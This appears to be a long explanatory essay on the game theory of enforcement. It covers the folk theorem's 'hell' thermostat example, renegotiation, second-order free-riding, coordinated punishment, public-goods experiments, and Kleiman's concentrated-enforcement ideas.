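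Some readers replied that the prisoners would have no reason to carry out the punishment. That is true of a simpler version in which the first violation sends every dial to 100 forever, because the punishment can't get any worse and each prisoner would do better by turning down. But in Taylor's version, a prisoner who turns down during the punishment lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees that round and causes another round at 100 instead of a return to 99. This isn't worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.7. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect for the reason Fudenberg and Maskin gave in the two-player case, which is that shirking restarts the punishment. This works even though the prisoners all experience the same temperature, because setting every dial to 100 holds down every prisoner's payoff at once.

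Scott Alexander had described a country with the same structure in his essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The country has no dictator, only two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. If the citizens expect one another to obey, each has a reason to obey, even though all of them would like the rules to disappear.

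Neal concludes from such cases that, because patient players can already cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to defect, giving them a harsher way to punish only lowers their minimax payoffs and makes more bad equilibria possible. This is right about very patient players, but less patient ones may need the harsher punishment. With a discount factor of 0.3, the future loss from grim trigger is equivalent to losing only about 3.9 today, less than the 5 a player gains by cheating. A penalty of 20 in the next round would be equivalent to losing 6 today and would deter cheating, provided the players could count on each other to impose it.

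Rowan's own proposal also lacks repeated dealings. The prisoners stay at 100 because they will face one another again in the next round. People who had already secured a good future could rely on the same mechanism only if they kept dealing with each other and punished anyone who let the culprits off.

### What happens when people act together

Many readers found the prisoners' behaviour absurd, and the last row of the table shows one reason. If two prisoners hold out at 30, the temperature falls to 98.6, which is cooler than if everyone had obeyed. A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that a single player could make alone, so two players may still gain by deviating together.

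It would take little to persuade a prisoner to hold out. If nobody else does, holding out eventually raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees. If somebody else is already holding out, the remaining dials will be at 100 anyway, so joining in lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees. If only the long run matters, holding out is worthwhile when there is more than a 30 percent chance that at least one other prisoner will do it. If the 99 others decide independently, each needs only about a one-in-280 chance of holding out to reach that threshold.

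*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a later LessWrong post, makes the same point about a single stubborn prisoner. Once one person is certain to stay at 30, the penalty is always at its maximum. The others can then turn down their dials without making anything worse, and soon everyone is at 30.

The post then proposes a rule that is harder to break. The prisoners start below 99 degrees and raise the required setting by one degree for each person who disobeyed in the previous round. Suppose they start at 89. If ten people hold out at 30, the others go to 99 and the temperature is 92.1, so the holdouts are worse off than if everyone had obeyed. An eleventh holdout would raise it to 92.3, so no one has a reason to join them. Getting the temperature below 89 would take 16 people instead of two. The method works up to about 30 holdouts. At that point, only 70 people are left to turn up their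 dials, and one more degree from each raises the average by 0.7 degrees, which only cancels the effect of one person turning down from 100 to 30.

At 99 degrees there is almost no room to make things worse, so the threat stops working once two people rebel. A less extreme rule leaves room for a penalty that grows with the number of rebels. If the same holds outside the example, the most oppressive rules are less likely to last than somewhat milder ones.

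Game theorists have proposed stricter kinds of equilibrium for groups. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. This requirement may be too strict, because the group might not stick to its new plan. For example, two players who are both defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma would gain by switching to cooperation together, but each would then want to defect again. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only joint changes that the group would stick to, so mutual defection is coalition-proof even though it is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

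The 99-degree rule fails both tests, since all 100 prisoners would gain by turning down to 30 together and none would then want to turn back up. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) gives a general result for repeated games in which a group can depart from the plan at any point. If all the players have identical interests, only the best outcome for everyone survives. But if their interests differ even slightly and they are patient, nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows is possible again.

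People can deter a group from abandoning an arrangement together by treating its members differently afterwards. In Ali and Liu's example, Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella are sharing, which is worth 2 a month to Bella. Sharing with Carol would be worth 3 to her, and Carol would rather share with Bella than live alone. But if Bella and Carol share, Carol moves in with Ann from the next month, and Bella gets 1 a month for living alone. This threat to Bella works because Carol likes Ann best, so the move rewards her. Bella compares one month at 3 followed by 1 forever with a steady 2, and stays with Ann if her discount factor is at least one half.

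The prisoners cannot use this method because they all feel the same temperature, but Alexander's citizens can because they kill only the person who disobeys. Two citizens who stop shocking themselves can expect to die even if they support each other, and the others could split the pair by sparing whichever one betrays the other first. Ali and Liu found that a group is much harder to split if its members can secretly compensate one another.

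Their result is limited as a guide to revolts because they assume that a group can agree to break the rules for the moment but cannot change what everyone expects to happen afterwards. In Alexander's country, if a large enough group openly refused to obey, the rest might conclude that nobody will enforce the rules any more, and the threats against individual members would then lose their force.

### When people can agree to forgive

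Players might also talk after an offence and agree not to punish. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that people would carry out punishments that hurt the innocent as well as the guilty. Under grim trigger, a player who has just defected could propose returning to cooperation, which would give both players $10 a round instead of $1. If they believe that cooperation can last, both gain by agreeing. But if players expect this agreement, they can defect without fear of punishment, and the threat no longer sustains cooperation.

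Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for equilibria without such temptations. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never have to follow one part of its plan when another part would be better for all of them. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would be better for all of them at any point.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass both tests if the punishment benefits the victim. A player who defects must then cooperate for a while as the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. During this penance the offender gets $0 a round and the victim gets $15, so the victim doesn't want to call it off. The offender accepts because refusing would earn only $1 and restart the penance.

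With the dollar payoffs, one round of penance deters cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Two rounds lower that minimum to about 0.37, nearly as low as the 0.36 for grim trigger. The players can therefore avoid endless mutual punishment if they are only slightly more patient than grim trigger requires.

Farrell and Maskin also consider a game in which credible punishment is harder. Two firms sell the same product and agree to keep the price high. If one cheats, the other can't easily hold down the cheat's profits in a price war without losing its own, which limits the punishments it will carry out. An agreement that gives the firms the largest possible joint profit can survive renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of that profit. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies and corrects a mistake in the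 proof behind Farrell and Maskin's general conditions. The corrected conditions are only slightly stricter, and the penance calculation above does not depend on the faulty step.

The 99-degree rule cannot survive renegotiation. Since every prisoner feels the same temperature, punishing one of them hurts them all, and they would all agree to skip it. With no punishment to fear, each lowers their setting to 30. Farrell and Maskin used similar reasoning for a version of stone, paper, scissors in which no punishment is possible. Their analysis covers two players, and they doubted that their definitions were right for larger groups, where some members might renegotiate without the rest.

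By contrast, the arrangement in which one player gets $2 and the other $14 can survive renegotiation. If the exploited player rebels, the penance gives the exploiter $15 a round, so the exploiter will insist on it. Renegotiation only gets rid of punishments that everyone regrets, so it doesn't protect people from punishments that somebody profits from.

A group can also discourage people from proposing to forgive. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats such a proposal as a move in the game. The players can respond by playing on in a way that hurts the proposer and rewards whoever rejected the proposal. Alexander's rule against speaking out would do something similar. The prisoners with the dials could not single out a proposer this way, because they cannot make one person hotter than another.

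### How anyone would end up there

The theory does least to answer the objection that it doesn't explain how the prisoners came to follow such a rule. The folk theorem shows that people have reason to comply if they already expect the others to choose 99 degrees and punish anyone who disobeys, but it doesn't show why they would expect this in the first place. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* leaves the question open and suggests that answering it takes behavioural economics and sociology as well as game theory.

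Replies to that post discussed how the rule could have arisen. The prisoners could hardly learn it by trial and error, because following it benefits a prisoner only if nearly everyone else already does. They would also be unlikely to choose it if they could discuss it first. A tyrant might have imposed it. Or it might once have been useful, perhaps because the prison used to be freezing, and then outlasted those conditions because nobody was allowed to question it. Taboos that forbid people even to discuss them might last in this way.

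One reader ran a small computer simulation in which each prisoner could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the 99-degree rule. Prisoners occasionally switched strategies, favouring those that had done well. In all ten runs, everyone had settled on 30 within 10,000 steps.

But the simulated prisoners started with randomly chosen strategies, so the result is evidence only that such a group is unlikely to fall into the bad equilibrium by accident. Another reader asked how long the prisoners would take to escape it if they all started at 99, or at a milder temperature such as 80. In Taylor's dialogue, Neal admits that a prisoner who has just seen someone disobey might reasonably expect that person to disobey again, whereas the equilibrium assumes that everyone immediately goes back to following the rule. A prisoner who doubts this has a reason to turn the temperature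 down too, so how long the rule lasts may depend on what people conclude from the first act of disobedience.

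## Getting many people to punish together

The prisoners with the dials can punish each other by turning a knob, and anyone who refuses to punish prolongs the punishment for everyone, including themselves. In ordinary life, someone has to confront the thief, testify against a neighbour or turn away a customer. That person gives up time or money, or risks harm, while everyone else benefits if the punishment deters further offences. Each member of the group may therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others, and a target who expects everyone to do this has little reason to fear punishment.

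### Second-order free-riding

A free-rider enjoys something that other people provide without helping to provide it. Second-order free-riding means leaving the cost of punishing wrongdoers to others.

Suppose ten farmers share an irrigation channel, and thieves take water from it at night. A farmer loses 6 by joining a patrol that catches and punishes thieves, but each member deters enough theft to save every farmer 2. Each member therefore saves the group 20 but gets back only 2, and so loses 4 overall. If all ten farmers patrol, each ends up with 20 − 6 = 14, but a farmer who stays home while the other nine patrol gets 18. If they all stay home for this reason, each ends up with 0. The farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma over punishing, even if none of them would steal water.

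The problem is less severe when offences are rare. Someone who contributes to a common project bears the full burden every time, whereas someone willing to punish bears one only when there is an offender. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) used this difference to explain how punishment could persist in large groups of unrelated people. Once punishers are common, they seldom have to act, and a small advantage for groups with many punishers can make up for what they lose by punishing.

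When nobody in a group offends, its members cannot tell who would punish an offender. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) points out that in such a group, punishers do exactly as well as people who cooperate but would never punish. The number of willing punishers can therefore fall without anyone noticing. When offenders appear, people who cooperate without punishing do better than the punishers, because they get the same protection without having to punish anyone.

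### Punishing people who do not punish

One solution is to punish second-order free-riders as well. The previous section described how this works among a few players who meet repeatedly. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied it in larger groups in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their evolutionary model, strategies that bring higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation, so nobody has to work out the best strategy.

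Boyd and Richerson's "moralists" follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose a person loses 5 points by following the rule, 3 by helping to punish an offender, and 20 by being punished by the group. If nearly everyone is a moralist, a person who breaks the rule saves 5 points but loses 20. A person who follows the rule but refuses to help punish saves 3 and also loses 20. Both do worse than the moralists, so moralists remain common.

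This calculation doesn't depend on whether the rule is good, so it would be the same for a rule that everyone must share their food as for a rule that everyone must wear a painful hat. That is why the title includes "or anything else": punishment can stabilize any behaviour, as long as being punished is worse than following the rule. Like the folk theorem, the model shows how a rule can last but doesn't predict which rule a group will have.

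It also leaves open why anyone would punish people who fail to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, consider the objection that each new level of punishment only moves the free-riding up a level. For example, one person could punish thieves but not those who let thieves off, and another could punish both but not those who fail to punish the people who let thieves off.

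Henrich and Boyd argue that the temptation to shirk shrinks at each level of punishment. Suppose a person has to punish a rule-breaker once a year, losing 3 units of payoff each time, and one person in twenty neglects this duty. Occasions for punishing the neglectful then arise only about a twentieth as often, so failing to punish them saves about 0.15 a year. At the next level, shirking saves less than 0.01. Henrich and Boyd also assume that people have a slight tendency to copy what most others do. At some level, this tendency outweighs the saving from shirking, and punishment at that level becomes stable. It then supports punishment at the level below, and so on down to the original rule.

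Both arguments start from a group in which most people already punish. A single moralist among people who ignore the rule would have to punish all of them, and nobody would help. Boyd and Richerson found that punishing can spread even when it starts out rare, if a lone punisher gains more from the resulting cooperation than they lose by punishing. But as Henrich and Boyd note, punishers then never become more than moderately common, because others can benefit from the cooperation without punishing anyone.

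### A boycott that nobody need like

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, by the economist George Akerlof (1976), uses the Indian caste system to show how people might enforce a rule that none of them supports. In his model, a firm that breaks the custom about who may do which jobs loses its customers, because anyone who buys from it becomes an outcaste too.

A simplified example shows why people would join the boycott. A town has 100 family businesses, and each earns 1 a year from trading with each of the others. A business could earn another 20 by hiring workers whom custom excludes. If it does, the other 99 stop trading with it, so it gains 20 and loses 99.

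One of those 99 owners may think the custom is foolish and want to keep trading with the offender. This owner loses only 1 by joining the boycott, but refusing would mean losing trade with the 98 others, who will boycott anyone who deals with an offender. Even if all 100 owners privately disliked the custom, each would still have good reason to follow and enforce it.

Second-order free-riding is not much of a problem here, because each participant in a boycott gives up only one trading partner out of 99, while the target loses them all. But a boycott works only if the owners can see who trades with whom and each expects the others to keep it up. If they do expect this, nobody breaks the custom and no boycott takes place. A visitor might then see no sign of coercion and conclude that the townspeople approved of their custom.

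A large enough group of businesses could ignore the custom and trade among themselves. If 81 did so, each would lose 19 in trade with the others and gain 20 from hiring freely. If only 79 did so, each would lose 21 and gain 20. The custom could therefore survive even if three-quarters of the owners were ready to abandon it.

### Waiting until enough others will punish

Neither model explains how punishers could become common in the first place. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that earlier models made this look harder than it is by assuming that punishers always act, even when alone. In small-scale societies, people gossip first, find out whether others agree and usually punish together.

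In their model, people form groups of 18 that last 25 rounds on average. In each round, members can contribute to a common project. In one version of the model, a contributor gives up 1 unit to produce 4 units of benefit, shared equally among all 18 members. The contributor gets back only about 0.22 units, so selfish people do not contribute unless they expect to be punished for not contributing.

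Before the first round, punishers give up 1.5 units of payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others have signalled, each punisher contributes and punishes everyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither. Nonpunishers free-ride at first, but they contribute in later rounds if the punishers have acted. People who intend to contribute fail to do so one time in ten.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also assume that punishers lose less when more people join in, because a badly outnumbered target is unlikely to fight back. A lone punisher loses 1.5 for each free-rider punished. Two punishers lose about 0.38 each, half as much in total. The table shows how quickly the loss falls as more people punish.

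| Punishers in the group | Cost to each, per free-rider | Cost to each of punishing all the nonpunishers once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Once everyone in the group contributes nine times out of ten, each member gains 2.7 a round. A lone punisher would lose 2.55 of this by punishing other people's lapses, and would never recover the 25.5 lost in the first round. Four punishers would each lose about 3 in the first round, including what they give up to signal, and then gain about 2.4 in every later round. They would be ahead by the third round, and each would have a net gain of about 54 by the time the group disbanded.

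Now suppose punishers act only if at least three others have signalled. This threshold protects them when they are rare, because a punisher who finds too few partners loses only the 1.5 spent on signalling. A punisher who finds enough partners gains about 54, so signalling is worthwhile if the chance of finding them is more than about 3 percent.

If groups form at random, rare punishers still don't have that chance. When one person in a hundred is a punisher, a given punisher has about a 1-in-1,600 chance of being grouped with at least three others, and the type dies out. But people in small societies don't live in random groups. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles use a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, which makes group members slightly more likely to be of the same type than chance would predict. If each groupmate of a very rare punisher independently has a 7 percent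 chance of being a punisher, the chance of finding at least three is roughly 11 percent. That is well above 3 percent, so punishers become more common.

In the full model, rare punishers can spread this way when they require up to three others. They cannot spread if they require more than three, or if each contribution produces only twice its cost. At that lower return, four punishers would each gain only about 11, and by the rough calculation they would need about a 12 percent chance of finding each other.

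Coordinated punishment can survive second-order free-riders, who contribute but never punish. Suppose punishment works only if at least four members of a group of 18 are willing to punish. In a group with more than four punishers, any one of them would do better by contributing without punishing. But in a group with exactly four, each is indispensable, because if one dropped out, the other three would do nothing and cooperation would never begin. The population settles at a mixture in which punishers' gains in groups with exactly four balance their losses in other groups. If second-order free-riders then appear, they replace the original free-riders rather than the punishers. Even with a threshold of four, groups get about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

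The model depends on punishers losing less in total when more of them punish a free-rider together. If their total loss were the same however many took part, punishers would have to be much more common before they could compete with non-punishers. Sending the signal must also involve a large enough loss that people don't gain by sending it and then leaving the punishing to others.

A more serious weakness of the model is that only cooperators punish. According to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), the result fails if free-riders can punish too. *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (Rand, Armao and colleagues, 2010) raises the same difficulty for evolutionary models of punishment more generally. But free-riders who punish cooperators have a second-order problem too, since other free-riders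 can benefit from the punishment without helping to carry it out.

Rare punishers can also spread when people interact only with their neighbours, as in the model in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (2010). Free-riders replace cooperators who do not punish, but not those who do, so punishers can take over the space that the other cooperators lose. This requires large enough punishments, and some free-riders must survive long enough to replace the cooperators who do not punish.

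*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses a model by Hauert and colleagues in which people can leave the common project and support themselves alone. When everyone in the project free-rides, people do better by leaving, and once most have left, cooperators and punishers have a chance to establish themselves. The model helps explain punishment in voluntary projects but is less relevant to people who cannot leave, such as the subjects of a ruler who closes the borders.

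### What people do in the laboratory

Economists test these ideas with public-goods games. In the standard version, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gains 0.6. The players then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's incomes.

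Fudenberg and Pathak point out in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (2010) that selfish players who reason back from the last round would never punish, and so would never contribute. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people do punish and contribute. Contributions fell over ten rounds when players could not punish, but were much higher when they could, and rose close to the maximum in groups that stayed together.

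A player who stays in the same group might punish others to get more out of them later. To rule this out in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter gave 240 students new partners in every round. Each token spent on punishing took three from the target. About 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. They paid to improve the behaviour of people they would not meet again, which second-order free-riders should refuse to do.

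People who free-ride on the project may still do their share of the punishing. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested this by first finding out who tended to contribute when others did and who did not. The selfish players contributed only when the others could punish them, but they punished about as much as the cooperative players. More people may therefore help carry out a threat of punishment than one would guess from how many obey the rule willingly.

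Punishment did not always leave the groups richer, because it uses up the punisher's money as well as the target's. Fudenberg and Pathak cite two experiments with the same three-to-one ratio, one in which players earned less than they would have without punishment and one in which they earned more.

### When people punish the cooperators

The results also depend on where the experiment takes place. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with 1,120 people in 16 participant pools around the world. When players could punish each other, they contributed an average of about 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens.

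Much of the difference came from players punishing others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and several western European cities, but common in places such as Muscat and Athens. Some of it was probably revenge by free-riders who suspected that high contributors had punished them earlier. Such punishment was more common in societies where the rule of law was weaker and surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation.

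Punishing high contributors weakens the threat against free-riders, because players compare the punishment they expect for withholding with what they expect for contributing. A player who withholds 10 tokens from the project saves 6. If low contributors expect to lose 7 through punishment and high contributors expect to lose nothing, the player is better off contributing. But if high contributors expect to lose 3 anyway, withholding adds only 4 to the expected punishment, and the player is better off keeping the tokens. The same punishment therefore deters free-riders in one city but not in the other.

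### Preferring to punish when others do

Most of these experiments have players punish without knowing what the others will do. In *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) found that the most common preference was to punish someone only if another person did too. This preference was especially common among people who were reluctant to punish first.

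Their result supports Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's assumption that punishers look for others to join them before they punish. A person's preference for punishing alongside others was unrelated to whether they preferred to contribute when others did, so people were not simply following a general habit of doing what others do.

It also means that getting people to punish together can be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In the farmers example, each farmer does better by staying in bed whatever the others do. But if each would want to join a patrol that already had a member, they need only one person willing to go first. Without that person, the group may let an offender go even if all the other members would have joined in. An offender who knows this has more reason to worry about the boldest member of the group than about the average one.

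### Separating the threat from the punishment

Punishment could raise contributions because players expect to be punished if they don't contribute, or players may contribute only after someone has punished them. To separate these two explanations, Fudenberg and Pathak had 132 people from Boston-area universities play the four-person game in ten-round blocks, with new groups in every round. In two of the six sessions, players saw after each round how much the others had punished them. In the other four, they found out only after ten rounds.

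People do not seem to have punished only to teach free-riders a lesson that would affect the next few rounds. They punished slightly more often when the punishment was hidden than when it was visible, and nearly a third punished someone even in the last round. They also contributed more when punishment was hidden, about 60 to 65 percent of their tokens compared with 35 to 45 percent when it was visible.

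Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that people kept contributing because they expected others to punish free-riders. They had no explanation for why people would punish more when the punishment was hidden, and hiding it may not have caused the increases in punishment and contributions. Only 44 people took part in the sessions with visible punishment. Contributions were low both in one of these sessions and in a session with hidden punishment on the same day, so the people who turned up may account for some of the difference. The experiment is better evidence that cooperation can survive without visible punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak mention that Vyrastekova and colleagues also found this in groups that stayed together.

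The players were also right to fear punishment. When punishment was hidden, a player who contributed 10 tokens less than the rest of the group saved 6 tokens but lost about 6.6 on average to extra punishment. The players learned their total punishment after the first ten rounds and contributed about as much in the next ten as before, so the news does not seem to have changed their expectations much.

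Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people get some satisfaction from punishing, perhaps because they are angry or want retribution. If so, the threat is credible because a free-rider facing an angry group can assume that some of its members want to punish. The chain store's owner, by contrast, had to make his rivals suspect that he might enjoy a price war.

Hidden punishment was still certain to take effect, but a threat works less well when the punishment may not happen. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) describes a public-goods game in which the punishment players chose might not take place. The possibility of punishment failed to support cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and players seldom punished free-riders.

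In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) let players announce in advance how severely they would punish each possible level of contribution. The announcements were free and not binding, and players chose their actual punishments after seeing what everyone had contributed. Contributions rose significantly, although purely selfish players would have ignored the announcements. Players may have learned from the announcements what the others considered a fair contribution, and how many of them cared enough to punish.

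The groups also earned more, but only in the long run. Masclet and colleagues then tried a version in which players could punish each other for failing to do what they had announced. Players threatened less, even though this rule might have made their threats more believable, and both cooperation and earnings fell back to the level of groups without announcements, or below it. Apparently, people preferred to make smaller threats when they could be punished for not carrying them out, and the exaggerated threats had helped the groups.

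## When the punisher cannot punish everyone

Even a punisher who is certain to follow through may be able to punish only a few offenders at a time, because police, courts and prisons have limited capacity. If ten times as many people break a rule but the police can catch only the same number, each offender's risk falls to a tenth of what it was. Each person's risk therefore depends on how many others disobey, which gives the people threatened a coordination problem.

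### One bullet and a hundred prisoners

Suppose a guard with a single bullet is watching 100 prisoners. If k of them run, he shoots one runner at random and the rest escape. Escaping is worth 1 to a prisoner, taking the bullet is worth −9 and staying is worth 0. On average, a runner gets

(1 − 1/k) × 1 − (1/k) × 9 = 1 − 10/k,

which is above zero only if more than ten prisoners run.

| Prisoners who run | Each runner's chance of taking the bullet | Average payoff from running |
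|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −9 |
| 5 | 20% | −1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9 |

Nobody running is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who ran alone would certainly be shot. Everybody running is also an equilibrium, because a prisoner who stayed behind would give up 0.9. No number in between is stable, because with nine runners or fewer, each would do better to stay, and with ten or more, anyone still inside would gain by joining them.

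Which equilibrium the prisoners reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a prisoner thinks each of the others will independently run with the same probability, running is worthwhile once that probability is above about 10 percent.

Making the punishment harsher is an inefficient way to prevent a mass escape. If everyone else ran, running would remain worthwhile until the loss from taking the bullet exceeded 99, eleven times what it is now. Giving the guard eleven bullets would also work, and he would not have to fire any if the prisoners knew he had them.

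### Shooting the lowest number

The guard can also prevent the escape with his one bullet. A commenter on Boing Boing's *One bullet, 100 prisoners* suggests giving each prisoner a number from 1 to 100 and announcing that the guard will shoot the runner with the lowest number. The prisoners can then reason as follows:

1. Prisoner 1 would have the lowest number whoever else ran. Running would certainly get him shot, so he stays.
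2. Prisoner 2 could run safely only if prisoner 1 ran too. He realizes that prisoner 1 will stay, so he stays as well.
3. Prisoner 3 realizes that both of them will stay, which would make him the lowest-numbered runner, so he also stays.
4. The same reasoning applies to each prisoner in turn, up to prisoner 100.

The guard still could not stop more than one runner, but a mass escape is no longer an equilibrium. Prisoner 1 would drop out, then prisoner 2, and so on.

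This argument requires the prisoners to know a good deal about each other. Prisoner 1 only has to believe the guard, but prisoner 2 must also believe that prisoner 1 is rational and believes the guard. Prisoner 3 must believe that prisoner 2 is rational and has worked out what prisoner 1 will do. Each further prisoner adds another layer, so prisoner 100 needs 99 layers of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Common knowledge of everyone's rationality would provide them, but real people rarely reason through more than a few. The reasoning is much easier if the prisoners decide in numerical order and in full view, with no chance to change their minds, because each then only has to see that everyone before him has stayed.

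The prisoners do not have to be certain that the others will stay. A prisoner has reason to run only if there is more than a 90 percent chance that someone with a lower number will run. If every prisoner has a 2 percent chance of panicking and running, the chance that someone with a lower number runs is about 86 percent even for prisoner 100. But if the chance of panicking is 3 percent, prisoner 77 has reason to run, and so does everyone with a higher number. Under the random rule, a 3 percent chance of panic would not give anyone else reason to run. Numbering the prisoners therefore removes the bad equilibrium, but it also lets those with high numbers hope that someone else will be shot instead.

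A prisoner who is willing to die causes a bigger problem. If prisoner 1 is certain to run, the other 99 can safely follow him. The guard would do best to give the highest number to whoever is hardest to frighten, because if prisoner 100 runs no matter what, he is shot and nobody else has a reason to follow.

### Tipping a car park

*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report for the US Department of Justice, uses a car park to show how the police might apply this idea. Every day, 1,000 commuters either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket by parking in spaces reserved for shoppers. They care only about the money. A single attendant can write up to 100 tickets a day.

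If all 1,000 commuters park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket and an expected loss of $3, so nobody wants to pay $10. But if everyone else pays, a commuter who parks illegally is sure to get a ticket. Both situations are equilibria. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected fine is exactly $10. Parking illegally is cheaper when more than 300 people do it, and paying is cheaper when fewer do.

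To make everyone pay without hiring more attendants, the authorities would have to raise the fine to about $100. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) give the general formula in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*. If N people might break a rule, the punisher can punish only M of them, and obeying costs C, then punishing at random rules out mass disobedience only if the fine is at least C × N/M.

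Four attendants would raise the chance of a ticket to 40 percent and the expected fine to $12. As commuters noticed this and began to pay, the risk would rise for the rest. With 800 illegal parkers left, the expected fine would be $15. Once there were fewer than 100, a single attendant could ticket them all, and the other three could move to another car park.

More enforcement can therefore lead to less punishment overall. If the commuters took five days to adjust, four attendants would write at most 2,000 tickets in that time. A single attendant would write as many in 20 days, and the car park would still be full of offenders.

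Kleiman argues that the single attendant could get the same result by starting at the front of the car park every day. The first 100 illegal parkers would then be certain to get a ticket. They would notice quickly, because two tickets in a row had only a one-in-a-hundred chance under the old system. Each space they left empty would let the attendant get one space further back, until nobody could park illegally without getting a ticket. The car's position determines who is punished first, as the prisoner's number did. In his 2009 book *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman calls this approach dynamic concentration. The police focus on one group of offenders, area or type of offence until people there obey, and then move most of their effort elsewhere.

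Warnings speed up the change. If the authorities announced that every illegally parked car would get a ticket and 900 commuters believed it, one attendant could ticket the other 100. Whether the threat was true would depend on how many people believed it. Kleiman warns against relying on this, because commuters who catch the authorities bluffing will be slower to believe the next warning. But he thinks authorities with enough attendants to ticket 70 percent of the cars can reasonably threaten to ticket them all if they have good reason to expect the warning to scare off the other 30 percent.

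Kleiman acknowledges that the commuters could overwhelm the attendant again by all agreeing to park illegally on the same day, but he considers this unlikely because offenders seldom coordinate so explicitly. An organized group could also defeat the front-first rule by sharing the fines, so concentrating punishment works best against people who cannot compensate whoever has to go first. A hundred tickets cost $3,000, or $3 for each of the 1,000 commuters, which is much less than the $10 each would pay to park legally.

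### When people can see what others have done

A rule that treats all offenders equally can be even weaker when people decide one after another. In the blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman describes two people, Al and Bob. Each can obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them. Al decides first, and Bob sees what he does.

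If Al breaks the rule, Bob can break it too and expect to lose $7.50, which is better than paying $10. Al foresees this and expects to lose the same amount himself, so he breaks the rule and Bob follows. If they had to decide at the same time, both obeying would also be an equilibrium, but moving first lets Al choose the outcome they both prefer.

The hundred prisoners could do the same under the random rule. They would have to commit to running or staying one at a time, in full view of each other, with the guard firing only after everyone had committed. The first prisoner could then run, confident that all the others would follow, because each would see that well over ten prisoners were going to run.

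An order of priority reverses this. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al when both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only offender if he broke the rule, so he obeys too, and nobody is punished.

### Offenders who learn by trial and error

Real offenders are less calculating than Al and Bob, and they may not know the odds. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) therefore combines this kind of game theory with computer simulations that include random variation. It finds that authorities can reach the low-violation equilibrium with less punishment if they concentrate on some offenders at a time rather than punish at random, especially if they give warnings first.

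samil's *Crime - punishment simulator* is a program based on a similar model in Kleiman's book. A probation officer can punish at most eight people a week. Each probationer starts with a different chance of breaking the rules, which rises whenever they get away with it and falls whenever the officer punishes them. If 40 people break the rules in one week, 32 of them get away with it and become more likely to do it again. If only eight do, the officer can punish them all.

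Erev and colleagues simulated four people who learned mainly from their own experience. In each of 200 rounds, a person could save 2 points by breaking a rule but risked a 3-point fine. The authorities could issue an average of one fine per round. When they fined one randomly chosen offender in each round, people broke the rule 79 percent of the time. When they fined every offender from the start, up to the total of 200 fines, the rate was 10 percent, because the simulated people learned to obey before the fines ran out.

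The advantage nearly disappeared when the authorities had too few fines or rarely detected offences. When they had resources for only one fine every ten rounds, people broke the rule 83 percent of the time if the fines were used early and 89 percent if they were spread out. Erev and colleagues also tried a one-in-ten chance of detecting each offence, with a fine ten times as large to compensate. People then broke the rule 54 percent of the time with early fines and 60 percent with spread-out fines.

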